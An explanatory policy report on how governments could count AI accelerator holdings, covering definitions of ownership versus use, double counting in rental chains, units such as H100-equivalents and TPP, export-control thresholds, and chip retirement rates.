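# Counting AI accelerators: how aggregate holdings can be tracked, reported and checked

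## What AI accelerators are and why governments want to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that artificial intelligence requires, many of them at once. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but more slowly and at greater cost. Companies use accelerators to train AI models and then to run them for users, a stage called inference. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. They descend from chips for drawing computer graphics and still have features unrelated to AI. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialized for AI.

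The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Researchers have proposed going further, with an international registry of chips or agreements that inspectors could check. All of these measures depend to some degree on knowing how many accelerators exist and who holds them, and it is unclear whether any government knows. On this question, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the policy newsletter ChinaTalk to count China's chips from public evidence, offers only the hope that US officials keep a credible estimate in secret.

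### From factory to user

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS, details the three main steps in making an accelerator. A designer produces the blueprint of the circuit. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuit onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant then cuts the wafers into individual chips, tests them and encases the good ones, now with stacks of fast memory. The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, several boards go into a server, and servers slot into racks. One common Nvidia server holds eight accelerators and draws about 10 kilowatts.

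A cluster is a group of chips that works as one system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the word even to chips in different places, though most clusters fill part or all of one data center, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

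Only a few companies design AI chips and make the key components and equipment behind them. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the main designers. All except Huawei send their designs to a single foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Three firms make most of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025, depends on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC. The list of designers is growing. In September, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that OpenAI has designed a chip for its own inference work.

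More companies become involved once the chips leave the factory. The designer may sell them directly to a server assembler, which builds them into servers and ships them on. Most chips end up with hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle). Others go to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Colocation operators supply only the building, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own hardware. Cloud customers are tenants in a looser sense, since they rent time on chips the provider owns.

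These arrangements can overlap, so three or four companies could each truthfully say they have the same chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, nearly all of it owned by others. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Outside investors or a data center developer may own part of the hardware through a joint venture, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records for some of xAI's data centers.

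### Why chips can be counted

An AI accelerator is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, whereas a dataset or trained model can be copied at almost no cost. Accelerators are also expensive and rare. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge reported an estimate by Sastry and colleagues that high-end data center AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A count can therefore leave out phones, laptops and game consoles.

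From facts like these Sastry and colleagues built a widely known case for compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a point at which to observe or regulate AI. Their argument rested on four properties:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in big buildings with a large power supply, and those are hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can keep other people from using it, which is much harder to do with an algorithm after publication.
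- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and read their speed off the specification.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Only a handful of companies carry out the critical steps of production.

Parts of the chip supply chain are more concentrated than the supply of sensitive nuclear technology. Some steps have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

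Parts of the February 2024 paper are now out of date. Sastry and colleagues were writing about clusters of tens of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s by June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth makes the biggest sites easier to find. Chip manufacturing has stayed concentrated to a greater extent than chip design. The paper put Nvidia's share of the data center GPU market at over 90%. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all accelerators sold and about two-thirds of the computing capacity. Comparing these figures overstates any decline, because the later ones include Google's TPUs and other chips that are not GPUs. Still, anyone counting chips from designers' sales records would need records from more designers each year, and would find no ordinary sale where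 a company designs chips for its own data centers. The foundry's records would cover both cases.

Governments have begun to use this bottleneck. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on advanced chips. One provision requires foundries and packaging plants to have a licence to transfer certain chips for designers who lack approved or authorised status, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

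The weakest of the four claims is quantifiability, at least in its strong form, which holds that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. A chip on the table is easy to measure, but verification is harder. Its proponents suggested an international registry but left open how to put an identifier on each chip cheaply and without damaging it. They also granted that an owner could hide a data center underground, and that knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are doing. Whether hardware is a good means of governing AI at all is also disputed.

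### What a total is for

How exact a count must be depends on the decision it informs. Planning for electricity and industry can tolerate the most error. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a million accelerators at 1,000 watts each imply about 2 gigawatts of demand, and a 20% error in the count would change that by 400 megawatts. This would matter a great deal to a local grid operator, but the operator would need to know which town the chips are in more than how many there are nationally. Economists already work with rougher data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted the growth of AI clusters from Epoch AI's public data and treated the Chinese figures as only a lower bound.

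Spotting a large undeclared cluster on the ground also takes little precision. A site with 100,000 accelerators would need something like 200 megawatts, and an observer who estimated 70,000 or 130,000 accelerators would still have found it. Outside researchers already track sites this way, and as of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. Finding the same cluster by subtracting what owners have declared from what factories have supplied is much harder. ChinaTalk put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts mixed chips into H100s by peak speed), but was confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would be less than 4% of that total, so an authority would need both supply and declarations to be right to within a percent or two to notice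 the gap.

A legal threshold requires an exact count only when the total is close to it; otherwise a rough estimate is enough. Under the BIS rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center that it knows will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure of speed weighted by the bit length of the numbers processed. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this at roughly 760 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers. A provider that rents 50,000 chips to such customers is over the limit on any estimate, but one that rents them 740 needs an exact count. The limit applies to the capacity that serves those customers,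 added up across linked sites, rather than to the full size of the data center.

Another US limit is a ratio. Export licence conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The limit applies to each product separately, so a total in H100-equivalents would not help to check it. Overcounting US shipments by 10% would raise the cap for China and Macau by 10%.

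Detecting diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one, requires even more detailed records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. An estimate with a more than fivefold range can show that smuggling is extensive, but it can't help stop a shipment. A hundred missing servers would not be visible in a world total and would appear, if at all, as a mismatch between what one party sent and what another received. The BIS rule is a small step towards records that could show this. Exporters now need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and recipients with headquarters in the US are exempt on condition of monthly reporting, according to Katten's *Commerce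 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Even perfect border records would miss rented chips, because these don't move. ChinaTalk attributes about a fifth of China's computing power to them.

Checking compliance with a treaty limit would probably be the hardest test of an accelerator count. No treaty caps accelerators today, so the accuracy needed has to be worked out from a hypothetical one. Two countries might agree to hold no more than 1 million H100-equivalents each, with each estimating the other's holdings from outside. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. With that margin, a country exactly at the cap could appear to hold anything from about 670,000 to 1.5 million, and its rival could not tell whether it was complying. The margin of error would have to be smaller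 than the smallest breach either side feared, even after allowing for undeclared chips. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles led to political pressure for a larger American programme.

### A total that moves

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

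That concentration makes counting easier, because the records of five owners would cover more than two-thirds of the total. Nvidia's disclosures, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, also show concentration, with four or five customers bringing in about half of its data center revenue. The difficulty is the remaining 29% of the total, which is held by neoclouds, AI developers, Chinese companies and a sizeable group of other owners that Epoch AI cannot fully break down. That share is many times larger than the error that would be acceptable for a treaty or a search for hidden clusters.

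Holdings can fall as well as rise, whereas cumulative sales only rise. Epoch AI's sales series makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, on the reasonable ground that recent purchases far outweigh old ones. That works for the whole world during a boom, but less well for a single owner, whose holdings shrink whenever it scraps old servers, sells them or returns them at the end of a lease. A chip that changes hands has to leave one owner's account when it enters another's, or the total will include it twice.

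## What counts as holding a chip, and the units used to add chips up

An authority needs a rule for who holds a chip before it can move the chip from one account to another. "Holding" a chip can mean at least four things, and for an AI chip, each may apply to a different company.

Legal ownership means having title to the chip, including the right to sell it. Physical possession means having the chip on one's own premises, where one can let an inspector in or remove the chip from its rack. Operational control means controlling who has access to the machine, what runs on it and when it is switched off. Use means having one's own work done on the chip, such as training a model or answering customers' questions.

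Suppose a colocation operator's hall contains 10,000 chips. A cloud company bought 6,000 of them and leases the other 4,000 from an investment fund. It runs all 10,000, keeps 1,000 for its own work and rents 9,000 to an AI developer. The cloud company holds 6,000 chips by ownership, 10,000 by control, 1,000 by use and arguably none by possession, since the chips are in another company's hall.

Counts by user and by owner differ just as much among real companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s and OpenAI 1.7 million. Its ownership data lists nearly all of that capacity under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Adding the users' figures to the owners' figures would double-count almost 3 million H100-equivalents for these two developers alone. Google, by contrast, owns more capacity than its research lab uses.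 Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, and the rest of Google's fleet served cloud customers and products such as search.

National totals also depend on the definition. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China has 15%, counted by the machines' location. Remote customers can use many of these machines, so location does not show who uses them. The China category in Epoch AI's *FAQ* covers buyers based in China and excludes anything Chinese companies rent abroad. A cluster in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

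### Hard cases

A developer that rents a whole site from a cloud company has most of the benefits of owning it. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment because it leases its data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. At such a site, a landlord owns the building, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Control is harder to assign, because the developer may decide everything that runs on the machines while the cloud company replaces failed parts and could cut off access. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the cloud company, which prevents double counting but would point an official who wanted to know who could train a very large model to the wrong company. A legal definition would do better to treat deciding what the chips run and cutting off access to them as separate powers.

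Ownership can be unclear. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX acquired in February 2026, runs two groups of data centers around Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II. In one version of its share prospectus, *S-1/A#1* (2026), SpaceX claimed "full ownership of training infrastructure". The next version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains a similar claim, along with the terms of three leases under which an xAI subsidiary rents computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases. The filing does not name the equipment's site.

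De la Maza's *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale* appears to describe one of these deals, in which a Valor fund buys $5.4 billion of hardware and leases it to the xAI subsidiary. The fund would then hold title to the hardware. But according to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, SpaceX's auditor treated the Valor leases as loans because the xAI side kept operational control of the chips and Valor behaved like a secured lender. An authority would therefore list these chips under Valor if it worked from title documents, under SpaceX if it worked from balance sheets, and twice if it accepted both.

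Use of the same sites is spread across even more companies. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (2026) reports that Google signed up in June 2026 for about 110,000 GPUs from October, at $920 million a month. A count by use could therefore change greatly within three months even if no chips move.

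Using a company's payments to estimate how many GPUs it rents would require guesswork. Google's price works out at about $8,400 per GPU per month, and at that rate Anthropic's payment would cover roughly 150,000 GPUs. If Anthropic gets older and cheaper chips, the number is higher. Some deals also involve no payment. Under an April agreement, SpaceX gave the coding company Cursor GPU capacity in exchange for staff, data and know-how.

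Under the terms Meta (2025) announced, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the joint venture for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns 20%. Epoch AI lists Hyperion as a future example of shared ownership, but the venture's $27 billion of development costs cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, not chips. Meta leases the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. If Meta supplies its own chips, it owns all of them, so a count should not divide them 80 to 20. Meta could also move them elsewhere when the lease ends. Where a venture does own chips, the count needs one rule for all partners. It can assign every chip to the operator or divide the chips by ownership share, but mixing the two rules would leave some chips uncounted and count others twice.

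A colocation operator can measure how much power a tenant draws, but it usually can't access the tenant's machines and may not know how many there are. Its contracts may also limit what it can tell an authority. It is a little unclear who possesses the machines, because the tenant may hold the only key to a locked cage. The simplest solution for a count is to record the machines' address, which is the same whoever has the key.

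Pledging chips as collateral has little effect on a count of who holds them. In March 2026, the neocloud CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against GPUs and a customer contract (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal*, 2026). As long as CoreWeave keeps up its payments, the lenders neither run nor use the chips, so a count can ignore them. Borrowers' names cause more difficulty. In May, CoreWeave (2026) disclosed another loan, of $3.1 billion, to a subsidiary called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC. If subsidiaries like this hold title to the chips, a registry has to link them to their parent, or one large owner will look like several small ones.

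Chips in a warehouse have an owner and a location, but nobody is using them yet. Epoch AI mostly counts chips once the designer has recorded the revenue, which can happen on delivery to a server assembler. Its totals therefore include some chips not yet installed in a server or data center, and exclude unsold stock at Nvidia. Whether to count uninstalled chips depends on the purpose. An estimate of current capacity should leave them out because they aren't running, but a count under a treaty limit should include them, since otherwise a country could stockpile chips and install them all at once.

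Possession at a known address is the best of the four definitions to base a count on, because each chip has only one address and an inspector can go there. But it is the least informative about who benefits from the chip, so each record would also need to list the owner, the operator and the main customers. The authority could then use the same records to total chips by address, owner, operator or customer, depending on what it wanted to know.

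### Counting the same chip twice

Rental chains are the most likely source of duplicates. Microsoft, for example, resells neocloud capacity, and Meta, a huge owner, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 chips and rents all of them to a cloud company, which rents 6,000 of them to a developer. If each company reports the chips it has available to use or sell, the authority adds 10,000, 10,000 and 6,000 and gets a total of 26,000 for 10,000 chips.

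One remedy is to ask only for chips owned, which gives 10,000 from the neocloud and nothing from the others. That is enough for a national total, but it gives no hint of who has the capacity. The alternative is to ask each company for a net figure:

net capacity = chips owned + chips rented in − chips rented out

The neocloud now reports 0, the cloud company 4,000 and the developer 6,000. The sum is again 10,000, because each rental is added to one party's count and subtracted from the other's. This works only if both parties to every rental report for the same date and in the same unit. If the developer is abroad and reports nothing, the total omits 6,000 chips that are still in the neocloud's building. The net figure is therefore useful alongside a count of owned or located chips, but is not a reliable replacement for it.

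Even if every report is accurate, a count by use can count the same chip twice. Two customers who rent the same chip on alternate days could each report one chip. The count therefore has to specify either a moment or a period to average over. With an average, each customer used half a chip.

### Four units

The simplest unit is the chip, but people can disagree about what counts as one. Colossus has more than 220,000 GPUs, including around 30,000 "units" of Nvidia's GB200, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* (2026). In Nvidia's naming, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs and one CPU, so the phrase could mean 30,000 GPUs or 60,000. Each of those GPUs consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. For the same delivery, a foundry that counted pieces of silicon could report 120,000 chips, an assembler that counted packages could report 60,000, and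 a cloud company that counted modules could report 30,000.

A count of chips also gives an old, slow chip the same weight as a new one. H100-equivalents (H100e) correct for speed. For each model of chip, Epoch AI calculates

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the model ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

and adds up the results. The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits the arithmetic is faster and less precise. The speeds are for dense calculations, meaning that they leave out the higher figures manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros. A Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

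Total processing performance (TPP) comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote its chip controls partly to simplify the calculations, and the rules now use the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it is half as fast, so the product is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The aggregate TPP of a site or group of sites is the sum of the TPPs of all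 its chips.

Megawatts measure the power that chips draw. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by their thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip draws over a sustained period. This figure excludes the rest of the data center, which roughly doubles the demand.

### One fleet in four units

A hypothetical fleet contains 100,000 H100s, 45,000 B300s (a later Nvidia chip) and 50,000 TPUv7s. An H100 draws about 700 watts. The B300 in its eight-chip server version performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, and draws about 1,100 watts. A TPUv7 performs about 4,600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 1,000 watts is a rough estimate of its power draw.

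| Model | Chips | H100e | TPP (billions) | Chip power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.58 | 70 |
| B300 | 45,000 | 102,000 | 2.43 | 50 |
| TPUv7 | 50,000 | 117,000 | 1.85 | 50 |
| Whole fleet | 195,000 | 319,000 | 5.86 | 170 |

If three companies each owned the chips in one row, the H100 owner would rank first in chips and megawatts but last in H100e and TPP. The TPU owner would lead in H100e. The B300 owner would have the fewest chips but lead in TPP by almost a third. The H100s make up 51% of the fleet by number and 27% by TPP.

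H100e and TPP give different totals because they treat 4-bit arithmetic differently. A B300 has a TPP of 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, and the higher figure is the one used. H100e is based only on 8-bit speed, so it doesn't reflect the B300's extra speed at 4 bits. Dividing the fleet's TPP by that of an H100 gives 370,000 H100s, 16% more than the H100e column.

The conversion rate between TPP and H100e depends on the chip, which is easy to miss. A limit of 12 million TPP allows about 760 H100s or about 220 B300s, but those B300s count as only about 500 H100e. Developers use 4-bit numbers more for running finished models than for training them, so TPP can overstate what a B300 adds to a training run, and H100e can understate what it adds to a service for users.

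### What the units leave out

H100e and TPP both measure peak arithmetic speed, but a chip often spends its time waiting for data. Epoch AI warns that its conversions ignore differences in memory and software, and considers the conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

Inference depends more on memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as 1 H100e, although it has about three-quarters more memory and can read from it over 40% faster. The mismatch is larger for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits on China. It counts as only about 0.15 H100e because it does arithmetic more slowly, but it reads from memory faster than an H100 does. A stock of 100,000 H20s would count as about 15,000 H100e but could serve far more users than 15,000 H100s could.

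H100e also leaves out the links between chips. Training one model on many chips requires fast connections, but 100,000 chips have the same H100e total whether they are in a single cluster or scattered over a hundred towns. The first US controls, in October 2022, included a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had links less than half as fast. The 2023 rule dropped the test and controlled the H800 based on its arithmetic speed alone. That closed a loophole, but TPP doesn't reflect how well connected a chip is. A count by site restores part of the missing information by showing which chips are in the same place.

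The main problem with measuring holdings in megawatts is that chips become more efficient. OpenAI disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e. A gigawatt therefore represented roughly 500,000 H100e at the earlier date and 900,000 at the later one, so power alone would have shown a bit more than half of the growth in H100e.

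It is also often unclear what a power figure includes. SpaceX puts Colossus and Colossus II at about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power", while Wccftech counts more than 770,000 GPUs there. At around 1,000 watts each, those GPUs would draw about 770 megawatts alone, or about 1.5 gigawatts including everything else in the buildings. Either SpaceX left out most of the overhead, some of the chips were not yet running, or one of the figures is wrong. Still, power is the only one of the four units that an outsider can estimate without knowing which chips are inside.

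The most useful figure in a declaration is the number of chips of each exact model. An official with a table of specifications can convert those counts into H100e, TPP or megawatts, and recalculate if the definition of a unit changes. A total such as 319,000 H100e can't be converted back into the number of chips of each model.

### Chips outside the definition

Every total also depends on which chips it excludes. Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022 and cover data center GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's and Huawei's chips. They exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because there are far fewer of them. The omission matters little in a world total, but it would leave a significant gap in a declaration by either company.

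Consumer GPUs are a larger group and harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, or a third of an H100's. It has much less memory than an H100 and lacks the fast links that large training runs need, but a company can put thousands of them in racks to run smaller models. Defining accelerators by speed alone would include millions of private computers, while defining them by intended market would leave out 30,000 such cards in a data center, or about 10,000 H100e. Counting the cards only at sites that hold many of them would avoid both problems, but only for sites that the authority knows about.

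A definition can also be too broad. National laboratories run large GPU clusters for physics and climate models as well as for AI, and Meta and Google use many of their accelerators to choose which ads and posts to show. These chips belong in a count of hardware, since their owners could switch them to training a large model, but not in a count of the computing power that AI developers are using now.

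## How installation, resale and retirement change the stock

Once an authority has decided who holds a chip and which chips count, it can update each owner's total with the arithmetic of a warehouse:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − retirements

Receipts are all the chips an owner gains in a period, new or used. Transfers out are chips that go to another owner in usable condition, and retirements are chips that leave service for good. Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 100,000 chips. It buys 50,000 new and 5,000 used chips, sells 12,000 to other companies and scraps 8,000. It ends the year with 135,000.

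In a total for the whole world, sales of used chips drop out, because each one takes a chip from one account and puts it into another:

world closing stock = opening stock + newly made chips − retirements

When chips are resold, the seller's subtraction and the buyer's addition cancel out in a national total only if both parties are in that country, so the total must also account for imports and exports. If 12,000 chips are at sea on 31 December, and the seller has already removed them from its account but the buyer hasn't yet added them, the world total is 12,000 too low. The seller can prevent this by keeping the chips in its account until the buyer confirms delivery.

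### From sale to power

The table follows one chip that a cloud company buys new. It shows how each event changes a running total of sales, the number of chips the company owns and the number it has switched on.

| Event | Chips sold | Chips owned | Chips powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer books the sale to a server assembler | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembler builds the server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company takes delivery | 0 | +1 | 0 |
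| Technicians install the server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company switches it on | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Chip fails | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Manufacturer swaps it under warranty | 0 | −1 and +1 | +1 |
| Company resells or scraps the replacement | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Total sales overstate the number of working chips, at first because some are not running yet and later because some no longer run. A count of powered chips understates how many a company owns, because it leaves out those in crates, in halls without electricity and under repair.

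Chips can sit in inventory before they are first sold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI. After the sale, the assembler needs time to build and ship the servers, and installation can take weeks or months more.

The last step is unusually easy to see at CoreWeave because it is a public company with little other business. Its presentations for the first half of 2025 indicated three months between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them. Late in the year, it installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the data center space. Getting that access can be the slow part. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives reported that a developer was behind schedule and that $6.9 billion of infrastructure was not yet in service, $2.8 billion more than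 three months earlier. At $30,000 per GPU, $6.9 billion would buy 230,000 chips, but the real number was smaller because the total also covers other equipment.

CoreWeave leaves such equipment out of its reported capital spending until the equipment goes into service. After the delay, the company cut its forecast of 2025 capital spending from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. An estimate of its chip purchases based on the new forecast could have missed chips it already had.

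The faster the stock grows, the more a lag between sale and operation matters. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If every chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, the running stock equals the total sold up to three months ago. At that growth rate, it is 19% below the total sold to date. With a five-week lag, it is about 8% below.

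A gap between chips bought and chips running can also arise because chips were diverted. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing ones may have gone to China. For the first few months, an outsider could not tell whether missing chips had been diverted or were waiting for a data center that was behind schedule.

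### Failures and repairs

Public evidence on how often chips fail is poor and gives little basis for estimating a national retirement rate. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives an annual failure rate of 9%, from a Meta study of its Llama model. If every failure were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, 69% of a batch would be left after four years and 57% after six. But a fault that interrupts a training run doesn't necessarily destroy the chip, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower. Goedecke, in a blog post on how long GPUs last, cites an online comment about an academic cluster that had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year.

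Warranty swaps leave an owner's total unchanged but can distort other counts. An estimate based on sales revenue misses both the loss of the old chip and the arrival of its free replacement, so the two omissions cancel. A count of the foundry's output includes both chips. The manufacturer might also repair the faulty chip and send it to a different customer, so a registry should list a faulty chip as returned to the manufacturer, and as retired only when someone has scrapped it.

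### How long chips stay in service

Many chips probably leave service because their owners no longer find them worth running, rather than because they break. The most commonly quoted evidence comes from company accounts, which spread the cost of a server over its "useful life", the number of years the company expects to use it. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years for GPUs and other hardware, according to Fortune (2026).

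Large technology companies lengthened the periods over which they depreciate servers between 2020 and 2024, according to National Law Review. But in January 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In the same month, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the resulting cut in depreciation at $2.92 billion. Two big buyers of AI servers made opposite changes in the same month, which suggests the periods depend heavily on management's judgment.

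The depreciation periods also cover machines that have nothing to do with AI, and owners don't have to follow them. A company can keep running a server after writing its value down to zero, or scrap it early. In late 2024, Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early and recorded charges of about $920 million, according to a filing quoted in the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Amazon attributed the decision to the pace of technology, particularly in AI. The charges are good evidence that early retirement happens, but they can't be converted into a number of chips.

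Critics think the chips' useful life is much shorter than companies assume in their accounts. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, believes it is two to three years. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years. Nvidia defends a figure of four to six years, based on how long its customers use the chips.

Part of this dispute is about money and has little bearing on a count. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson warned that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years, according to Gulf News. That would worry a lender, but a chip worth a tenth of its original price can do as many calculations per second as it did when new. Rajgopal (2026) tells investors in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong and the investment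 is poor.

The evidence points to longer lives for old chips. Goedecke notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and that the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In 2025, a CoreWeave customer with more than 10,000 H100s renewed its contract two quarters early at a price within 5% of the original. Owners also have little reason to scrap chips while rents are rising, and CoreWeave reported in November 2026 that rents for the A100 and H100 generations had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

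These reports come from companies that benefit if chips are seen to last a long time. CoreWeave, for example, borrows against its GPUs. The reports also cover only the chips that have lasted, so a TPU still running after eight years doesn't show how many others from its batch are gone.

Limited electricity could lead providers to retire chips that still work. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a provider that can't get more power may earn more by replacing its old ones. An old chip is not worth running at all if its power and cooling cost more than its output can earn, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Retirements could therefore stay low during a chip shortage and rise sharply once supply catches up. A fixed annual retirement rate would be wrong in both periods.

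When a data center replaces its AI chips, it may sell the old ones. According to Rajgopal, the market for used AI chips is thin. Princeton CITP adds that this market would have to absorb each generation within 12 to 18 months, before the next one arrives. If few buyers come forward, the replaced chips will be stored or scrapped. If many do, chips will move from a few large owners to many small ones, some of them too small to have to report, and the official total would fall even though nobody had retired a chip.

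### A life of four, six or eight years

Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years typical for Nvidia's chips. How much this assumption affects the total depends on growth. If the computing power bought each year is g times the previous year's, and every chip lasts exactly L years, then

share still in service = 1 − 1/g^L

where the share is a fraction of all the computing power ever bought. With g = 2.3 and L = 4, it is 1 − 1/28, or 96%. The table adds a slower growth rate and a case in which purchases have been level for ten years, for which the share is simply L/10.

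| Growth in yearly purchases | 4-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1.5-fold | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| None, for ten years | 40% | 60% | 80% |

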